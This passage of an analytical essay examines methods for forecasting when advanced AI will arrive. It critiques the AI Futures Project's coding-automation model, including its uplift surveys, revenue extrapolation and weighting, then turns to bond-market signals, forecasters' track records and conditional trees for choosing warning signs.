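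The reply about RE-Bench is convincing. The argument about long tasks is plausible, but it doesn't establish how soon or how sharply the curve bends, and the forecast date depends on both. Lifland accepted that without this kind of growth, full automation of coding by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though still above 10%. He also accepted that the number of freely chosen parameters was a reason to distrust the forecasts, and said he had probably tuned the parameters somewhat to his existing beliefs unintentionally.

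Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. By the time of titotal's critique, an updated model gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for full automation of coding. The rebuilt model of December 2025 put the date about three to five years later than the original had. Most of that change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and less of it from new data.

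### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for looking beyond time horizons: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend upwards. Uplift seemed to have a clearer endpoint. An uplift of 2x means engineers work twice as fast with AI.

The simple version of the method assumes that the gain above 1x grows exponentially. If u₀ is the uplift now and d is the doubling time in months, the uplift u after t months satisfies

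u − 1 = (u₀ − 1)·2^(t/d)

The time until uplift reaches the level U of an Automated Coder is therefore

t = d·log₂((U − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for the present uplift, five months for the doubling time and 20x for the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

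The forecast depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. Halving the uplift adds one doubling time to the forecast. The table varies only the present uplift and keeps Kokotajlo's other two estimates.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low result of a METR study | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | High result of the same study | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
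| 1.7x | Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | 4.8 | 24 | August 2028 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic's employees, April 2026 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Greenblatt's figure covers all labour in AI research, and the speed-up for coding alone is presumably higher. The survey's figure is probably too high.

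### The employee surveys

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys at Anthropic. In September 2025, a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Seven months later, the geometric mean was 4x with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain above 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings in seven months, about one every two months.

Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend on the company's version of the ECI, so the forecasters treated the gain as if it had taken about a year, the time it would have taken to reach the same capability on trend. This gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought the true figure was longer. With 3.5 months, his forecast would have been November 2027 instead of May 2028.

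A growth rate based on two surveys is fragile, especially when the surveys report different averages and may cover different kinds of employees. If the first figure should have been 1.5x, the doubling time would be almost five months.

The forecasters admit that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth rate is still informative unless the bias has increased. This is right if employees exaggerate by a constant factor. If they always report twice their true gain, for example, the doubling time is correct and only the present level is wrong, so correcting it delays the forecast by one doubling. But the bias may well have changed, because enthusiasm for AI coding tools also grew during those months.

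METR has since looked at newer polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated such answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If 12x were used as the coding uplift in the simple formula, less than one doubling would remain, or about four months.

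### What 20x would mean

The endpoint is also less clear than it seems, because a large speed-up doesn't show that AI can work without engineers. Suppose engineers produce one unit of software a day without AI and 20 units with it. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI only if the AI would produce more than one unit a day by itself. An AI that can't finish a project without engineers produces nothing alone, however much it speeds up their work. A reader of the August update raised this objection and asked for direct evidence that AI can work independently of human coders.

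The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually learns all of them. The forecasters consider it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever. They are probably right about the long run, but surveys of engineers who work with AI can't show when AI will be able to do the last few tasks. The full model also puts the Automated Coder at 32x instead of 20x, which by itself would add almost four months to the simple forecast.

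### Revenue

In December 2025 the group had been sceptical of revenue as an indicator. It noted that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation some weight, but objected that revenue trends change all the time and that no level of revenue clearly corresponds to a given level of AI.

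The August version links revenue to capability instead of to the calendar. So far, the leading company's annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If R₀ is revenue now, then after a rise of E points it should be

R = R₀·10^(E/15)

If the ECI keeps rising at its current 15 points a year, revenue would grow tenfold a year. Because revenue growth depends on the ECI, a slowdown in building data centres would lower the revenue forecast too, and faster research by AI would raise it.

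Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters use five- to sevenfold growth because they expect the pace to slow soon. Revenue also depends on things the ECI does not measure, such as the share of its computing power a company uses to serve customers and its profit on each answer. Even with those held constant, the relation between revenue and capability might not be exponential.

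To get a date, they still have to guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it achieves an Automated Coder. Reaching 20 times its present revenue, for example, would take 16 months at tenfold annual growth and 18 to 22 months at the slower rates. If the guess is off by a factor of two, the date changes by only five months at sixfold growth.

### Weights set by judgement

Each method gives a probability that the Automated Coder will have arrived by any given date. The model combines them as a weighted mixture:

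P = w₁·P₁ + w₂·P₂ + w₃·P₃

The weights w add up to 1. Each forecaster chose his own instead of deriving them from a record of past accuracy. The group gives uplift the most weight overall, partly because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would have than what time horizon or revenue it would have. They also expect uplift to follow an exponential more closely than time horizons do, though they grant that time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. They rank revenue lower because it measures coding ability less directly.

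These reasons address how easy each indicator is to extrapolate, but not how accurately it can be measured. Estimates of present uplift range from 1.04x to 4x, and with a five-month doubling time, the two ends of that range produce dates 31 months apart. That seems a good argument for giving uplift less weight, or for weighting the three methods equally, since forecasters with little or no record generally have trouble beating equal weights.

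In August the choice of weights made little difference. If the three methods gave 50%, 45% and 55% for some date, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would produce 49.5%, and equal weights would produce 50%. The weights would become important if the methods' estimates diverged, but the forecasters would still have no outcomes on which to base the weights.

### Do the three methods agree independently?

Kokotajlo wrote that he was struck that the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently", and this made him slightly more confident. He said he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would produce.

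The raw data do come from different places: METR's tests, surveys of Anthropic's employees and companies' revenue figures. But much of what turns these data into dates is common to all three methods:

- The part of the model that represents coding uses an estimate of present uplift in every version, including those based on time horizons and revenue.
- All three use the same forecasts of compute, human labour and the effect of AI on research.
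- The revenue method depends on the ECI, and so does the correction to the doubling time of uplift.
- Anthropic supplied the surveys, its revenue growth informed the revenue method, and one of its models persuaded Kokotajlo to lower the time-horizon requirement.

The same three people also chose the parameters for each method, after publishing or reading forecasts of when the Automated Coder would arrive. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Lifland did see results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland on the doubling time.

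Fast growth also explains some of the agreement. A quantity that grows sixfold a year reaches ten times its present value in 15 months and 100 times in 31 months. Two forecasters could therefore disagree tenfold about the target and still name dates little more than a year apart.

If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.8, averaging the methods would reduce the error variance by only 13%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high because the methods have so much in common. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence may be reasonable, as long as it stays small.

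### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also uses *AI 2027* itself as an indicator. The scenario gives monthly figures for many quantities, so the forecasters can compare them with what has happened and estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. They estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in early 2026 and at roughly 70% to 90% in August.

They then stretch the scenario's dates accordingly. The scenario begins in April 2025, or 2025.25, and the calculation places the Automated Coder at the start of 2027. The forecast is

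date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/pace

A pace of 90% gives March 2027, 75% gives mid-2027, and 60% gives early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier based on the 75% figure.

The overall pace of 65% hides large differences between the quantities. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted at that point. It argued that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which have less to do with what AI can do in practice. Revenue was at 80%, and a member of the group replied that it had since passed the prediction.

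If 17% is taken literally as a pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2035. The forecasters attribute the low figure partly to a change in their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, which makes it awkward to express as a pace. That explanation is fair, but it is uncomfortable that the indicator with the most weight in their model was among the furthest behind in their grading.

The result also depends on which predictions they choose to grade. In August they removed old predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, some of which had been too high. This may have raised the measured pace. Their largest error was in predicting public attention to AI. One member of the group later suggested leaving that measure out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have produced earlier dates. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China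 would consolidate its AI companies in mid-2026, but it is hard to say what that implies about when an Automated Coder will arrive.

Kokotajlo sees the grading result as another case of convergence, but it adds less than a separate source of evidence would, because some of the grades are for uplift and revenue, which the other methods also use.

### How each forecaster adjusts the model

None of the three forecasters treats the model's output as final. The table gives their August forecasts for the Automated Coder after adjustments.

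| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo accepted the model's result apart from the extra month and a slightly narrower range. Lifland moved his forecast later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data could delay progress. He had similarly adjusted the forecast from the model behind *AI 2027*, which gave December 2028 when his own median was 2030. In August, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

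Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. Among other things, he suspected that AI's reliability and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill and so slow the growth of uplift.

The three forecasters share a model and largely the same evidence, yet their medians are more than two years apart. Kokotajlo's three methods gave results much closer together, so the forecast depended more on who chose the parameters than on which indicator he extrapolated.

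### The November test

Besides dates, the model predicts how much AI will speed up AI progress along the way, and new evidence on this soon appeared. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

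Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They calculate that AI's contribution was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If METR is right, the assumption that pushed the rebuilt model's dates back in December 2025 was too cautious.

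Greenblatt, whose estimate had informed Kokotajlo's figure for uplift, was also surprised. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The group responded by keeping only the model's simulation runs in which AI had sped up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. This is a form of weighting by past performance, because runs that contradict the evidence get zero weight. In the remaining runs, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI that would make all human researchers at a company unnecessary, was February 2027. When the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date was later because the acceleration was less abrupt.

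However, filtering can't fix a model with the wrong structure, and runs that had such a low probability under the model are a weak basis for a forecast. The group therefore also tried several simpler extrapolations. One extended the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) linearly and gave July or September 2027. Another extended employees' reports of their own uplift and gave mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

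Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for this revision. Anthropic removed from the report much of what METR considered most informative, and a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said the report "is missing too much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. At the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.24x, and the August model would have much less to explain.

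The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks that people who changed their forecasts sharply after the report should have done so months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a very different conclusion from work inside OpenAI, where the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The METR and OpenAI results could both be accurate, since METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks and real work is messier. A forecaster would then have to decide which kind of task matters more for automating AI research.

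The end of 2027 should provide a clearer test, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown in development. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes there won't be one, but in the same post they urge the companies to pause.

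## Signals about advanced AI that have no outcome to be tested against

AI that can do every job as well and as cheaply as people has not yet arrived, so no indicator has a measured correlation with its arrival. A forecaster can instead look at bond prices, which may contain a forecast because they depend on what investors expect of the distant future. She can also consult people who have a record of predicting AI over shorter periods, or work out in advance which events would change her mind most and watch for those.

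### Why advanced AI should raise interest rates

People who expect to be either much richer or dead in twenty years have little reason to save. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract money, so interest rates rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that investors who expected either explosive growth or extinction from AI would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

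In the simplest model, the real rate is

r = ρ + δ + γ·g

where ρ is impatience (the return people want for waiting even if they will be no richer), δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ is aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

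Long-term bonds should react years before advanced AI arrives. Suppose growth stays at 1% for ten years and then jumps to 30%. If investors were certain of this, the real rate on a 20-year bond would be 16.5% today. If they were unsure, the rate would be much lower than a simple average of the possible rates, because investors average the bond's possible values instead. With normal growth, a promise of $1 in 20 years is worth about $0.67 now. With explosive growth, it is worth about $0.04, because everyone will be rich by then. A 10% chance of explosive growth therefore gives a price of 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.04 = $0.61, which implies a rate of 2.5%.

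| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after ten years | Real rate on a 20-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 11.5% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

In January 2023, when Chow and colleagues first published the argument, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They inferred that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it. Their post *AGI and the EMH* argues that markets were decisively rejecting an arrival within ten years. That claim is reasonable if it means that investors did not think an early arrival likely, but low rates can't rule out a 10% chance, which would raise rates by only about half a percentage point. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not showing up in interest rates three years later.

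### Evidence and objections

The argument requires real rates to rise and fall with expected growth, but earlier studies had found a weak or even negative relation. Chow and colleagues attribute this partly to how those studies estimated inflation. In September 2023, for example, US inflation was 3.7% and falling. A model based on past inflation would have predicted about the same for the following year, whereas professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Chow and colleagues avoided the problem by using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years.

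This is less evidence than it appears. The longest series, Britain's, begins in 1985 and contains only three non-overlapping ten-year periods. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the data points are not independent, and they add surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. They report that real rates rose when expected growth did. To avoid outliers, they dropped cases in which expected growth had changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The signs of the results stayed the same when they kept these cases, but the argument about AI applies the relation to a jump of 29 percentage points, far outside the data.

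There are also theoretical reasons why rates might not rise:

- Explosive growth lowers the value of saving only if people get less out of each extra dollar. If AI also creates new goods that they badly want, such as treatments that extend life, money may be as useful to them as before.
- Uncertainty makes people save more as a precaution. With aversion of 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in yearly growth lowers the real rate by half a point.
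- The gains may go to people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds get poorer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

Another objection is that an investor who expects advanced AI soon gains little from a bet that pays off only when she is dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. She might spend more now instead, but interest rates would move only if tens of millions of people did the same. She could profit earlier if other investors came to share her view, but then she would have to predict both AI progress and their opinions.

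Interest rates also respond to what AI companies are doing now. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) describes how investment in data centres pushes rates up, though lower housing investment offsets this for now. A rise in rates could therefore reflect current data centre construction rather than a forecast of explosive growth.

### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They measured changes in the yields (market interest rates) of ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after,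 and also tried a window of 15 days on each side. Because the windows often overlapped, they used a regression that adds up the effects of all releases near a given day.

Bond yields fell around the release of AI models. For some bonds the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

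Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a decline of this size could be chance by replacing the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the yields forwards or backwards in time. They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts. The median forecast date for general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases ("faster") and further away around the time of 13 ("slower"). The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

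| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 13 slower | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The evidence for a link is fairly good with the shorter window and weak with the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi reported falling yields in an earlier version of their paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024. Some newer data also support the link, since yields fell around the "faster" releases of 2025.

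However, the direction is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. In a simple model like theirs, each release would have lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors in late 2022 would have needed to put that probability at 2.9% a year or more, or about one in four over ten years. That is hard to believe if the same market supposedly dismissed transformative AI. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's.

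Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. They propose that faster growth would make US government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. But the price of insurance against a US default mostly did not change around the model releases, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields fall after releases of closed models but rise after releases of models that anyone can download.

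Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, object to the long windows because a lot of other economic news arrives in six or twelve weeks. They used three-day windows around largely the same release dates, and estimated the natural rate, which is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the days around AI releases, but rose by about one point over the whole period. A forecaster who watched only the level of rates might have read that rise as growing belief in transformative AI, even though AI news had, if anything, lowered rates.

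This supports the original finding but does not independently replicate it, because the dates are nearly the same. The estimates also fell by an average of 0.23 points around US central bank meetings, so a decline of this size is not unique to AI news.

These studies make it plausible that bond investors pay attention to AI. But a forecaster can't get a usable weight from them, because she can't tell whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates. Even the equal weights that Dawes recommended require knowing each indicator's direction.

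### Forecasters with a short-term record

A forecaster could instead rely on people who have predicted recent AI progress well. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, who did well on benchmarks and badly on revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue. The 81% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 684 ranges behind it cover only five results.

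They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many forecasters had doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three levels, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

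For a long-term forecast, the most useful comparison is between people with different expectations. Half of the group expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. By Bayes' theorem, if both camps predicted the evidence equally well, it gives no reason to move towards either. Epoch AI suggests this can happen because two people may agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

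In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, ran a tournament that asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent results on short-term questions about world events) to predict AI progress. Both groups underestimated it. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI models reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave less than a 50% chance to the scores that models later reached on three benchmarks. The Institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on near-term questions and how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

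In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that people who practise on short-term questions learn to assume that things will usually change more slowly than expected, which may be a bad habit for questions about the next twenty years. He also argues that records can reward the wrong forecaster when the event is rare. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one person correctly says 2% every year while another says 0%. There is a 67% chance that twenty years will pass without a catastrophe, in which case the person who said 0% will have the better record.

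Skilled forecasters also disagree about the long term. Samotsvety, Sempere's forecasting group, expects more change from AI than the forecasters in the Institute's tournament did. In Philip Tetlock's early research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. A later study of forecasts made 25 years ahead found a good Brier score, 0.07, but those forecasts concerned things that change slowly. If an event happens in 7.5% of cases, a forecaster who says 7.5% every time also scores 0.07.

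Sempere's doubt seems justified for questions about 2050. It applies less to the many forecasts that now put major milestones in 2027 or 2028, because people have been tested over similar periods. But the type of question still matters, because someone can be good at predicting benchmark scores without knowing which score would allow a company to do without its engineers. Cooke's calibration weights would have the same problem, since they also depend on test questions that resemble the real one.

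### Choosing warning signs by their expected value

To build a conditional tree, the Forecasting Research Institute starts with the long-term question and works back to events whose outcomes will be known much sooner. Experts name events that would change their minds. For each event, they estimate how likely it is and give two forecasts for the long-term question, one if the event happens and one if it doesn't. These answers form the branches of the tree, and later events can be added to each branch.

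These numbers give every event a value before anyone knows the outcome. Let p be the current forecast of the long-term outcome, q the probability of the event, p₁ the forecast if the event happens and p₀ the forecast if it does not. One measure of the event's value is the expected squared change in the forecast:

V = q·(p₁ − p)² + (1 − q)·(p₀ − p)²

If the forecaster's probabilities are right, V is also the amount by which learning about the event will lower her expected Brier score.

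Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI will run a small company for a year without human help by 2028. She will raise her forecast for human-level AI to 70% if this happens and lower it to 20% if it does not. The numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%. The event's value is 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04, which equals the fall in her expected Brier score from 0.21 now to 0.17 once she knows whether the event happened.

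The table compares this event with two others, again with invented numbers.

| Event by 2028 | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs a small company for a year | 20% | 70% | 20% | 0.040 |
| A model passes 90% on a new mathematics benchmark | 90% | 32% | 12% | 0.004 |
| AI makes a decade's worth of medical discoveries in a month | 1% | 99% | 29.3% | 0.005 |

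The benchmark result has little value because she already expects it. The medical breakthrough would nearly settle the question, but it is so unlikely that she will probably learn almost nothing by watching for it. People tend to propose dramatic signs like this one, and the calculation corrects for that tendency.

In a study published in 2024, the Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions related to whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then forecast the risk of extinction conditional on the answers to such questions. Based on these forecasts, the average question resolving by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This suggests that the method finds better questions, but their value was estimated only from how eight people said the answers would change their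 views.

A tree also fixes an indicator's weight before the result is known. In the example, the forecaster's numbers make the AI-run company 5.4 times as likely if human-level AI arrives by 2035 as if it does not, so she can't easily explain the company away if it appears. The result will help test her 20% estimate, but checking the 5.4 ratio would take many cases in which human-level AI did or did not follow.

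In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to find warning signs without these probabilities. They ask experts to list the milestones on the way to advanced AI and draw an arrow from each one to any others it would make possible or easier. Milestones with many outgoing arrows are called "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of gas. For instance, if learning from a handful of examples would help AI with robotics, scientific research and office work, that ability deserves more attention than one that leads to no other milestone.

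The map records why a milestone matters, which a conditional forecast leaves out, and experts can draw it even if they are uncomfortable stating probabilities. But it doesn't show how likely a milestone is or how much forecasters should change their forecasts when it is reached. A canary with many arrows would have almost no value by the Institute's measure if everyone already expected it next year. It makes sense to use the map to find candidates and conditional forecasts to choose among them.

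Both methods can include only the paths the experts think of. Sempere suspects that in AI the right hypothesis is often missing from the list, and points out that observers generally failed to predict the rise of large language models. A forecaster can add new events to the tree as the technology changes. But if she adds one after it has happened, she will already know the result when she sets its weight, as Hirdt did when he revised the Redskins Rule.
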